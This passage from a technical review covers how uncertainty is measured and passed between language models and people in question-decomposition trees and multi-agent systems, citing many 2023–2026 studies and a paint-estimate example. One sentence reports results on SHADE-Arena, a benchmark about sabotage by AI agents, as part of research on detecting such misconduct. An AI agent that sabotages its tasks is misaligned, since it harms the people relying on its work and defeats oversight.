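People can improve with feedback as well. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* summarizes two classic experiments. In the first, by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980), participants answered a long series of questions, learned after each one whether they had been right, and became less overconfident over the series. In the second, by Hal Arkes and colleagues (1987), participants lost their overconfidence after feedback on just five problems that were harder than they looked. According to the paper, feedback has to be detailed and consistent, and giving people more information is not enough.

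Neither result, as summarized, shows that people got better at recognizing which of their answers were wrong. Five deceptive problems could lead someone to lower every confidence estimate, which would improve calibration on hard questions but worsen it on easy ones. Lessons from one level of difficulty may also not carry over to another, since participants in *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* who had passed the easy level overestimated themselves at the harder ones.

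Michael and colleagues describe an easier method: asking people why they might be wrong and, more specifically, what information they lack. This reduces overconfidence without requiring any marked answers. It seems well suited to workers who see only part of a problem, like Ought's judges with their 200-character quotes, although they would still have to guess what the rest contained.

Feedback is harder to arrange in a tree than in a laboratory. The worker who read 12 feet off the gymnasium drawing returns one number and never sees the paint bill. Even if the school later finds that it overspent on paint, the worker can't tell from that which of the four subanswers was wrong. Someone would have to measure the classroom wall and send the result back to the worker who gave the wrong number.

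## What reaches the node that combines the subanswers

A worker's confidence, however well calibrated, is useful to the parent only if it arrives with the subanswer. The worker who read 12 feet off the gymnasium drawing may have hesitated between 12 feet and 9 because the sheet was badly labeled. If the worker returns only "12 feet", the parent gets the same text as it would from someone who had measured the wall.

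*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss in systems where language models hand work to one another. An uncertain decision handoff occurs when one component commits to an uncertain decision and passes the result to another to act on. This can lead to confidence laundering, in which the decision arrives as a well-formed search query, a fluent answer or a filled field, and the receiving component relies on it more than is warranted.

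Their example is a model that has to choose one of three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the top query both times, so the receiver can't tell a firm choice from a near-tie. If $\Phi$ turns the probabilities $\pi$ into a single query and $g$ is any estimate of risk that the receiver makes from that query alone, then

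$$\Phi(\pi_1) = \Phi(\pi_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(\Phi(\pi_1)) = g(\Phi(\pi_2))$$

The receiver may still notice that a query is badly worded, but it cannot tell how uncertain the sender was. Shi and colleagues measure this loss by the entropy of the sender's probabilities, which is 0.23 for the firm choice and 1.10 for the near-tie, almost the maximum for three options.

They also found that giving receiving models a signal of the sender's uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every model they tested. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the receivers learned which answers to doubt, because a receiver that lowered its reported confidence on every answer in response to any warning would also become less overconfident.

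A further experiment comes closer to that question. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires facts from several sources, by searching the web. It answered each question 20 times. The researchers grouped answers with the same meaning and labeled a question uncertain if the answers were widely spread. They then tested how well a predictor could recover this label from different kinds of handoff:

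| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Answer and the model's internal activations | 0.874 | 0.893 |

The label records whether the model's answers varied, not whether they were right, so a model that repeats the same mistake 20 times counts as certain. The accuracy column may also overstate the predictor's skill. In a related analysis, the model was highly uncertain on 79% of 600 questions. If the predictor faced a similar mix, it could have matched the written description by answering "uncertain" every time.

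The experiment also can't show that a single number is too little to pass on. Activations did best because the predictor could turn them into a better estimate of uncertainty than the score in the second row, but that estimate is also a single number. If the sender had calculated it and passed it on, the receiver would have reached the same AUROC.

### What a single figure leaves out

The better argument, from Shi and colleagues, is that a confidence score can mark an answer as risky without showing why, and different causes call for different remedies. In their example, a model has to find the birthplace of the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight*. The search results list two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The model reports that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. Given a confidence of 60%, the receiver would know to be careful, but it might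 check where Zimmer was born, which was never in doubt, when it should ask which composer the question meant.

Suppose the parent in the paint tree receives a wall area of 1,200 square feet with a confidence of 55%. It needs only the confidence figure to choose what to recheck first or to apply the product rule, and a paragraph of explanation would be harder to use.

A list of rejected alternatives shows the parent how much the result would change if the worker's answer were wrong. If the other candidate is 900 square feet, the bill is either $2,667 or $2,000, so a recheck is probably worthwhile. If a different worker is equally unsure whether a gallon costs $40 or $41, the bill changes by only $50. Both workers report 55%, but the parent can safely ignore the second one's doubt. The parent can also check the alternatives against new evidence, such as a ceiling height in another subanswer.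 The list doesn't help if the right answer isn't on it.

A written reason can help even when the worker has no doubts. A parent who knows that the question is about classrooms would spot the mistake at once on reading "Height taken from the gymnasium drawing". A worker who is wrong but has no doubts reports high confidence and no alternatives, so the reason may be the parent's only chance to notice the error. But someone has to read the reason, and it can persuade the reader as well as inform them.

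The same group tested some of these options in *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They split the evidence for each question between a sender and a receiver. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the sender read the first third of the passage. The receiver never saw that part, but got the sender's handoff and then the rest of the passage in two steps. Both used the model Qwen3-8B, with a small trained network to revise the answer. The table shows how many final answers were right:

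| What the sender passed on | BoolQ (of 1,000) | StrategyQA (of 480) | Mathematics (of 314) | HotpotQA (of 512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Sender's own answer, before the new evidence) | 709 | 313 | 281 | 245 |
| Probabilities of the candidate answers | 781 | 320 | 282 | 242 |
| Short summary of the sender's evidence | 825 | 352 | 285 | 254 |
| Probabilities and internal activations | 840 | 361 | 287 | 263 |

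For the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ and StrategyQA, the probabilities amount to a single number. On BoolQ, the receiver with that number corrected 144 of the sender's mistakes but changed 72 right answers to wrong ones. It did better on both counts with the summary, a few sentences about the evidence, correcting 169 mistakes and changing only 53 right answers to wrong ones.

On HotpotQA, where answers are open-ended, the sender passed on the candidates from four attempts. The receiver could choose only among those, and with the probabilities alone it corrected one mistake and introduced four. The mathematics set is multiple choice, so the right option was always on the list. In one example the researchers picked out afterwards, the sender gave 92% to a wrong option and 5% to the right one. The receiver, which also had the activations, raised the right option to 77% after reading a separate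 derivation and to 87% after reading a check of it.

How the receiver uses a number also matters. A network with a different design, given the probabilities but not the summary or the activations, reached 819 on BoolQ, close to the summary's 825. It did worse than the summary on the other three sets, so design probably doesn't fully explain the advantage of text. But the summaries described evidence, not the sender's doubts, so the experiment supports passing on reasons for an answer more directly than passing on reasons to distrust it.

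Activations did best in both experiments, but *LProp* has to be refitted for each new model, and a person can't read activations. A tree that includes people or commercial models whose activations aren't accessible has to rely on figures, alternatives and text.

### How PropUQ-MAS passes risk along

A parent that receives a warning may still leave it out of its own report. *PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a chain of four models. In the problem, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third of them swim away, and another third go into a cave. The planner correctly worked out that 12 remain. The critic suggested that the second third might refer to the 24 penguins still there, which would leave 16, and its risk of error was 0.75. The next model adopted this reading with a risk of 0.20, and the last one answered 16 with a risk of 0.10. Each later figure reflected only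 how safe that model's own step looked and left out the critic's doubt.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, found that this omission makes it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. They studied two systems in which several models answer a question and revise their answers after reading one another's. The token probability of the final answer separated right from wrong with an average AUROC of 0.63 when the models were copies of Llama 4 Scout, and 0.62 with GPT-4o mini. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities over every answer given along the way raised AUROC to 0.70 and 0.71, which was most of the total improvement. Giving a revision more weight if the answers behind it were confident raised AUROC further, to 0.75 and 0.74.

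Liu and colleagues calculate how much risk each node inherits. Their method treats an answer as wrong if the node makes a mistake of its own or accepts a mistake from a sender. For a node $v$, let $u_v$ be the local risk, meaning the chance of a mistake of its own. Let $r_s$ be the total risk of the answer from sender $s$, and let $\alpha_{sv}$ be the probability that $v$ accepts that answer if it is wrong. The node's total risk is

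$$r_v = 1 - (1-u_v)\prod_{s}(1-\alpha_{sv}\, r_s)$$

This is called a noisy-OR, because any one of the possible causes is enough to produce an error but each acts only with some probability. Suppose a node has a local risk of 0.05 and receives two subanswers, one with a risk of 0.3 that it accepts with probability 1, and another with a risk of 0.1 that it accepts with probability 0.5. The chance that nothing goes wrong is 0.95 × (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.63, so the total risk is about 0.37. If the node reported only its local risk, its reported confidence would be 95% instead of about 63%.

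The calculation takes one pass from the leaves to the root. In the penguin chain, it raises the last model's risk from 0.10 to 0.74. The formula reduces to the product rule if a node makes no mistakes of its own and accepts everything. Like that rule, it assumes that mistakes are independent.

The acceptance probability is hard to observe, since nobody knows during a run which messages are wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore have each model report, from 0 to 1, how far it relied on each message. When a message was wrong, receivers that reported the least reliance repeated the error 5% of the time, and those that reported the most repeated it 97% of the time. This shows that models report fairly accurately whether they have copied an answer, but not that they can tell a wrong message from a right one.

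The researchers tested the method on grade-school mathematics, medical questions and programming, with four models and three ways of connecting them. For final answers, the median gains were 7.32% in AUROC and 41.36% in the prediction rejection ratio. This ratio measures how much accuracy improves as the riskiest answers are dropped, where 0 is no better than dropping answers at random and 1 is perfect. For intermediate answers, the average gains were 6.10% and 47.58%, respectively. The percentage gains in the rejection ratio are large partly because some starting values were tiny. In one case, a rise from 0.045 to 0.209 counts as a gain of 361%.

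In one of the three arrangements, a summarizer combines the answers of three other models, like an aggregating node. There, the AUROC of stated confidence rose in 11 of 12 combinations of model and subject, from 0.60 to 0.65 on average. Results with token probabilities were more mixed, and the method made a few of them worse. The benefit came mainly from passing the risk along, and the acceptance scores contributed little. When Liu and colleagues set every score to 1 for one of the models, AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.044.

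These measures all assess ranking, so they don't show whether 37% of the answers with a total risk of 0.37 are wrong. Like the product rule, the formula passes any overconfidence up the tree.

The formula treats every accepted message as another way to fail. That is right for the paint tree, which needs all four of its subanswers, but wrong for a node that receives several answers to the same question. In another of the paper's examples, four painters each work three eighths of a day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each one works. Two models wrongly divided the total by four and got 47.25, while a third correctly answered 189. The summarizer relied on the two wrong answers, and the method sensibly raised its risk from 0.10 to 0.47. But if all three models had answered 189 with the same local risks and the summarizer had fully accepted them, the formula would have given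 a risk of 0.52, although three matching answers should be reassuring.

### Receivers that correct mistakes

A receiver can also correct errors in the messages it is given. *PropUQ-MAS* partly allows for this, since a node that rejects a message inherits little of its risk and can end up safer than its sender. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, object that this isn't enough, because a riskier message can never lower the receiver's risk when local risk and acceptance are held fixed. But once a receiver has rejected a message, its risk should be lower if the message was probably wrong. Rejecting a correct message may mean replacing a correct answer with a mistake, and the noisy-OR has no term for that.

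Their method, published in October 2026, learns two effects for each exchange between a sender and a receiver. One, $\delta^{(0)}_{sv}$, applies if the sender was right, and the other, $\delta^{(1)}_{sv}$, if the sender was wrong. Either can be positive or negative. The method weights them by the sender's estimated risk and adds them to the receiver's local score $b_v$, which is its risk expressed as log-odds:

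$$r_v = \sigma\Bigl(b_v + \sum_s \bigl[(1-r_s)\,\delta^{(0)}_{sv} + r_s\,\delta^{(1)}_{sv}\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts log-odds back into a probability. For example, suppose a receiver with a local risk of 0.20, or log-odds of −1.39, has rejected a message, and the method has learned that such a rejection adds 2 to the log-odds if the sender was right and subtracts 1 if the sender was wrong. When the sender's risk is 0.1, the adjustment is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7, which raises the receiver's risk to 0.58. When the sender's risk is 0.8, the adjustment is −0.4, which lowers the receiver's risk to 0.14. With an acceptance of zero, *PropUQ-MAS* would leave the receiver's risk at 0.20 in both cases.

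Ganguly and colleagues tested this method on Qwen3 models of three sizes. On mathematics and medical questions, it had a higher AUROC than their version of *PropUQ-MAS* in 42 of 54 comparisons. Where a summarizer combined the answers of other models, its average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.66 for *PropUQ-MAS*. *PropUQ-MAS* had the higher AUROC in several comparisons with the largest model, mostly when the local risks came from token probabilities.

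The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because it learns from runs with marked answers and *PropUQ-MAS* needs no training. The new method also beat a fairer competitor, a network that learned from the same exchanges without separate effects for right and wrong senders, every time, but only by about 0.02 on average. Allowing for correction seems to help a little, and much of the advantage over *PropUQ-MAS* may come from training.

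The method also needs the receiver's answer to estimate the risk, so it can flag a finished tree for rechecking but can't warn a node in advance. Correction may also be rarer in a decomposition tree than in these tests. Every model in the sequential and summarizer systems that Liu and colleagues tested saw the original question and could have solved it alone. The root worker in the paint tree has never seen the drawings and can correct a wall height only if something else in the tree contradicts it.

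### How people read a model's answer

When a person combines the subanswers, the wording of each one affects how much the person trusts it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and had them estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, and others saw trivia answered by GPT-4o. The researchers expected most participants to know too little to answer the academic questions themselves, which puts them in much the same position as a parent that can't check a subanswer.

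The participants never saw the models' confidence, which was measured from token probabilities. When they read the models' default explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Their judgments also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' confidence did. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes that the explanations didn't convey.

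The choice of questions probably made the overestimation larger. The researchers selected questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. People used to more reliable answers could not have known that this set was unusually hard. The selection can't explain people's poor discrimination, though, because the set also contained many questions on which the models were confident.

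In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues used explanations of three lengths, each opening with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but the answers were no more accurate. If a parent asks for written reasons, a worker can therefore gain its trust just by writing more. Keeping all reasons to the same short length would remove that advantage.

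The wording also had an effect. When it matched the model's confidence, so that a doubtful answer opened with a phrase like "I am not sure", people's estimates came closer to the answers' real accuracy, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People do use a warning if it reaches them, even an imprecise one.

The improvement depended on having a good signal to put into words, which here came from token probabilities rather than from asking the models how sure they were. If the wording were based on stated confidence as uninformative as that in the isotonic recalibration tests, it would still reach the person who combines the subanswers, but it would give them little help in deciding which ones to recheck.

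## Agreement among repeated answers as a measure of confidence

A parent that can't see a model's token probabilities and doesn't trust the model's stated confidence can ask the same subquestion several times and check whether the answers agree. They should agree if the model has learned the fact and differ if it is guessing.

Suppose the school district asks a model ten times for the height of a classroom wall, each time in a fresh context and with some randomness in how it writes its answer. The district then groups the answers that mean the same thing, so "9 feet", "nine ft" and "108 inches" count as one answer. A simple rule can do this for measurements, but for free text a language model usually has to judge which answers match. If seven answers are 9 feet, two are 12 feet and one is 10 feet, the parent gets 9 feet with a sample agreement of 0.7.

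Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, takes all the groups into account. If $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$, it is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

For the wall heights, this gives 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0 when all are identical to 2.30 when all are different. If the three minority answers had all differed from one another, sample agreement would still be 0.7, but entropy would rise to 0.94.

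Both measures go wrong when a question has several right answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of asking a model 20 times for an over-the-counter headache drug. Twelve answers are ibuprofen and six are acetaminophen, both correct, so acetaminophen gets a confidence of only 0.3. On the 12,000 factual questions they wrote, Llama 3.1 70B was right 48.0% of the time when there was one correct answer and 61.7% when there were six, while its average agreement fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. They propose adding up the token probabilities of the sampled answers instead of relying on the most common one. In a decomposition tree, the parent can often avoid the problem by writing a subquestion with a single right answer, such as one that asks for the *cheapest* suitable paint instead of any suitable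 paint.

### Disagreement-Based Abstention

Repeated sampling changes only the random element in an answer. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, also changed how the model reaches the answer. In their method, Disagreement-Based Abstention (DBA), a model answers a question directly and then again by decomposing it. If the two answers differ in meaning, the model replies "I don't know".

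One of their questions is which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The subquestions are which countries were the founding members, what their capitals are, and which capital is northernmost. In the assistive version of DBA, the model receives all the subquestions and answers them in one response. In the incremental version, it answers each subquestion in a separate call without the original question or the other steps, like a worker in an isolated workspace. The researchers checked every decomposition by hand, so a disagreement should come from a wrong fact or a mistake in following the steps rather than a bad decomposition.

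They tested nine models without web access on 1,433 questions from six sets. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B and 32B, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and GPT-5.1. For one baseline, they asked the model "Are you sure?" after its direct answer. For another, they showed it 15 examples of when to answer and when to say "I don't know". For a third, they used agreement among seven direct answers.

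The table shows how well each method detected wrong direct answers for GPT-5.1 with assistive DBA. Recall is the share of wrong answers that a method flags, precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The column for flagging every answer is calculated from the error rates and shows the F1 a parent would get without any detector.

| Question set | Wrong direct answers | F1, flag every answer | F1, "Are you sure?" | F1, DBA | AUROC, "Are you sure?" | AUROC, DBA |
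|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 14% | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Bamboogle | 15% | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA | 26% | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| FRAMES | 28% | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| CRAG | 35% | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| MuSiQue | 46% | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

DBA can catch wrong answers that a model confirms when asked if it is sure. On Bamboogle, the published ratios imply that GPT-5.1 answered 19 of 123 questions incorrectly. When asked, it withdrew seven of those answers and confirmed the other 12. DBA flagged 14 answers, of which 12 were wrong, so it caught at least five errors that the model had confirmed.

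Madhwal and colleagues discuss GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B in detail. DBA had a higher F1 than "Are you sure?" in 17 of the 18 combinations of these models with the question sets. But F1 is a weak measure for the small models. Qwen3 8B was wrong on 88% of Bamboogle, so a parent that flagged every answer would get an F1 at least as high as DBA's 0.93. DBA's AUROC of 0.82 is better evidence that it separated right answers from wrong ones. Across the 18 combinations, assistive DBA's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.91. Results for the other strong models were more mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on CRAG, "Are you sure?" had an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.45 for DBA.

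CRAG was difficult for DBA because the strongest models often reached the same wrong answer by both routes. DBA missed 60% of GPT-5.1's mistakes on CRAG. Flagging any answer that failed either DBA or "Are you sure?" raised F1 to 0.75 and AUROC to 0.81, so the two methods caught partly different mistakes.

DBA's advantage over ordinary sample agreement is smaller than the main comparison suggests. There, a model kept its answer if at least four of the seven samples agreed, a lenient rule that caught only 5% of GPT-5.1's mistakes on MuSiQue, compared with 59% for DBA. The researchers also scored agreement by the number of matching answers, which is a more sensible way for a parent to use it. Averaged over three question sets, the AUROC of this score was 0.72 for Qwen3 8B, compared with 0.74 for DBA; 0.75 compared with 0.78 for Qwen3 32B; 0.65 compared with 0.81 for Llama 3.3 70B; and 0.76 compared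 with 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DBA was clearly better only for Llama.

When the direct and decomposed answers disagree, that is a reason to recheck the answer, but not to prefer the decomposed one. When GPT-5.1's direct answer differed from its decomposed ("assistive") answer, both were wrong in 67% of cases, only the direct answer in 15%, and only the decomposed answer in 18%. DBA also flags the whole question without locating the bad subanswer. In a tree, making the same comparison at every node that splits its question could narrow the search. The tree would have to use decompositions that had not been checked by hand, but Qwen2.5 72B wrote usable ones in 103 of 120 cases.

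### When a model repeats its mistakes

If a model misreads a badly labeled drawing the same way ten times, its agreement is 1 and its semantic entropy is 0. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often models agree with themselves on a wrong answer. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course ran models from the GPT-4.1 family 50 times on each question, for a total of 265,000 answers. The table covers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

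| Model | Most common answer right | At least 80% agreement | Wrong despite that agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, was the most consistent but no more accurate than mini. A parent that accepted every answer with at least 80% agreement would have accepted a wrong one nearly half the time. Ding suggests, without testing it, that later stages of training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right.

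Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer stayed the same in content on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. A parent with a multiple-choice subquestion should therefore shuffle the options between samples. Some GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so the true error rates may be a little lower than the measured ones.

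Newer models can have the same problem. In a smaller test, Ding asked Claude models 48 of the questions ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached 80% agreement. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares agreement among five answers with a small trained add-on that scores a single answer. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark about sabotage by AI agents, all five answers were identical for 62% of the items. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.560, and the add-on had 0.665 with a fifth of the compute. Across all the datasets, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

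### Errors shared between models and between people

A parent could ask different models, or different people, in the hope that they make different mistakes. The benefit depends on the correlation $\rho$ between their errors. When a parent averages $n$ equally good estimates, the result is as precise as an average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The juries made of a single Qwen3 model, with correlations of about 0.95, show how little repetition can add: ten such votes are worth about 1.05 independent ones.

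*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. At that correlation, ten models would be equivalent to 1.3 independent ones. Spiro cites a 2014 paper for a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, which would make ten people equivalent to between 2.7 and 5.3 independent ones.

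This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so two forecasters who answer 50% to everything have perfectly correlated errors even though they share no misconception. The human range also comes from a separate group of people who answered other questions. Ought's judges disagreed widely about the same argument steps, but nobody appears to have compared people, different models and copies of one model on the same questions.

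Multiple-choice tests give clearer evidence on models, because researchers can see whether two models pick the same wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. In Ding's test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and picked the same wrong option on ten of them. Their general preferences for certain answer letters would have produced a match only 38% of the time.

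*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more wrong answers when they have the same developer or base architecture, and when they are individually more accurate. A parent should therefore choose models from different developers, but it may gain less from this as models improve.

Models can also be combined by weighting their estimates instead of taking a majority vote. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected probability estimates from 15 models on prediction-market questions. He used 160 older questions to learn how much weight to give each model, then tested the weights on 94 questions that were settled after all the models' training data ended. The weighted combination had a better Brier score than any single model or simple average. Even models with overlapping mistakes can add information, but a parent needs past questions with known answers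 to learn the weights.

### A correction for unanimous votes

Ten matching answers don't prove that an eleventh would match, let alone that the answer is right. A simple correction adds a small number of imaginary votes, $\nu$, to each possible answer. If $n_c$ of $N$ samples give answer $c$, and there are $m$ possible answers, the corrected share is

$$p_c = \frac{n_c+\nu}{N+m\nu}$$

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) uses this formula for robots that must judge whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. With four options and $\nu = 1/2$, ten votes out of ten become 10.5/12 = 0.875, which leaves about 0.04 for each of the other options. If all four subanswers in the paint tree had unanimous votes like these, the product rule would give the root a confidence of 0.59 instead of 1.

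The right value of $\nu$ depends on how often a model repeats its mistakes, so Derner fits it to labeled examples. GPT-4.1 was right only 52% of the time when its answers to GPQA questions largely agreed. A unanimous vote of ten would give a confidence that low only if $\nu$ were about 4.4.

A correction assigns the same confidence to every unanimous vote, however large the correction is, so the parent still can't tell which of them are wrong. This matters when most votes are unanimous. Derner tested three models, each with and without a reasoning step, and between 74% and 98% of their votes were unanimous. A robot that acts only above some confidence threshold will then act on all the unanimous votes that an instruction is "clear" or on none of them. In two of the six setups, the fitted correction put these votes below the threshold, and the robot never carried out a clear instruction.

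### Agreement compared with stated confidence

Derner tested current small models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, in November 2026. After calibration on labeled household instructions, the probabilities stated in a single response were about as informative as votes from ten samples, with average Brier scores of 0.190 and 0.189. (The score here adds up the errors on all four options and runs from 0 to 2.) Combining the vote with the model's own ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk improved the score to 0.165.

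*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* compares sample agreement with stated confidence on 17 sets of questions, using three open models that reason at length. The combined signal in the table is the plain average of sample agreement and the mean stated confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer.

| Signal | Samples | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, science | AUROC, humanities |
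|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement with stated confidence over two samples worked better than using either signal alone over eight. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so many answers tie, and stated confidence can break those ties. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as both signals counted.

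Stated confidence was better than agreement on average, but agreement was better on some subjects. With eight samples, agreement had an AUROC of 0.900 on competition mathematics, compared with 0.817 for stated confidence, and 0.668 on law, compared with 0.594. Ding found neither measure clearly better in a test of GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. For a parent that can request a second sample, the best-supported choice is to ask for a confidence figure both times and combine the figures with agreement.

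### Training a model to predict its own samples

Repeated sampling would be unnecessary if a model could learn to state in one response the confidence that agreement among ten responses would indicate. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach this to Gemma 3 4B, a small model that reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its AUROC was 0.554, barely better than chance.

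The model first answered 2,000 training questions ten times each. Cacioli counted how many of the ten answers were right and turned the count into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, followed by the target. Unlike agreement, these targets require an answer key. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, agreement is 100% but the target is 5%. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal, but that signal is also based on counting right answers, so a parent can't use it without already knowing the answer.

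Under the preregistered plan, the training data included only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers. Almost all of these had a target confidence near 95%, so the data contained hardly any examples of low confidence. The model's AUROC fell to 0.509 and its accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the plan's rules, this result meant the project should stop.

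Cacioli then departed from the plan and trained the model on all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. Training with the same targets shuffled among the questions gave 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching each target to its question, not just on practice with the format. The model now almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated 5% and 77.1% of those it rated 95%. A parent could easily correct these two figures, but would have no way to rank the answers within each group.

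Even with the fix, accuracy was only 49.7%. On MMLU, a set of questions from many subjects that was not used in training, AUROC reached only 0.616. The result needs replication because it comes from one training run of one small model, and the fix was made after the first attempt had failed.

### The cost of sampling

Asking $k$ times at each of $n$ nodes takes $kn$ calls. The larger paint tree, in which each of the four subquestions splits into four more, has 21 nodes, so ten samples per node take 210 calls instead of 21. This assumes that each node passes a single answer up to its parent. If every sample at a parent instead generates its own subquestions, and each of those gets ten samples, the total is 10 + 400 + 16,000 = 16,410 calls.

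Stopping early avoids much of the sampling. Ding replayed the recorded answers with a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed. The rule used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, and the most common answer was wrong just as often. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the reduction was 82%.

The school district could ask each of its 400 subquestions twice and continue to ten samples only if the two answers differ. If they match on 320 subquestions, it needs 640 calls for those and 800 for the other 80, for a total of 1,440 instead of 4,000. It could make even fewer calls by skipping the extra samples when choosing one answer over the other would hardly change the bill.

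DBA uses nearly as many tokens as sampling. Madhwal and colleagues found that its assistive version used 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, compared with 6.5 times for agreement among seven samples and 1.3 times for asking "Are you sure?"

Early stopping does not correct repeated mistakes. A model that reads the gymnasium drawing twice will probably report 12 feet both times, and the district will then stop asking. The district would learn more by replacing the second reading with a different source, such as the classroom's own drawing or a tape measurement.

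## ProbTree, which picks the most confident answer at each node

A second source helps a parent only if the parent can tell which source to believe when they differ. *Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ProbTree, which answers each question in a decomposition tree in up to three ways and keeps the answer with the highest confidence. That confidence counts toward the confidence of the node above, so ProbTree is an early example of a language-model system that passes numerical confidence up the tree. The original results come from text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI no longer offers.

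### How ProbTree scores an answer

One test question asks when the religious order that founded Harvard College arrived in the region served by the Rainbow Times, a newspaper. The model first writes the whole tree of questions, giving each node at most three children. The root here has three children: which order founded Harvard, which region the newspaper serves, and when #1 arrived in #2. ProbTree replaces #1 and #2 with the first two answers before it asks the third question. The first child splits again into who founded Harvard and which order that founder belonged to.

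ProbTree scores any text the model writes by averaging the logarithms of its token probabilities. For a text of $L$ tokens, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

A score of 0 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1. A score of −0.1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.90 per token, and −1.0 to about 0.37. ProbTree gives the split the same kind of score, based on the wording of the subquestions.

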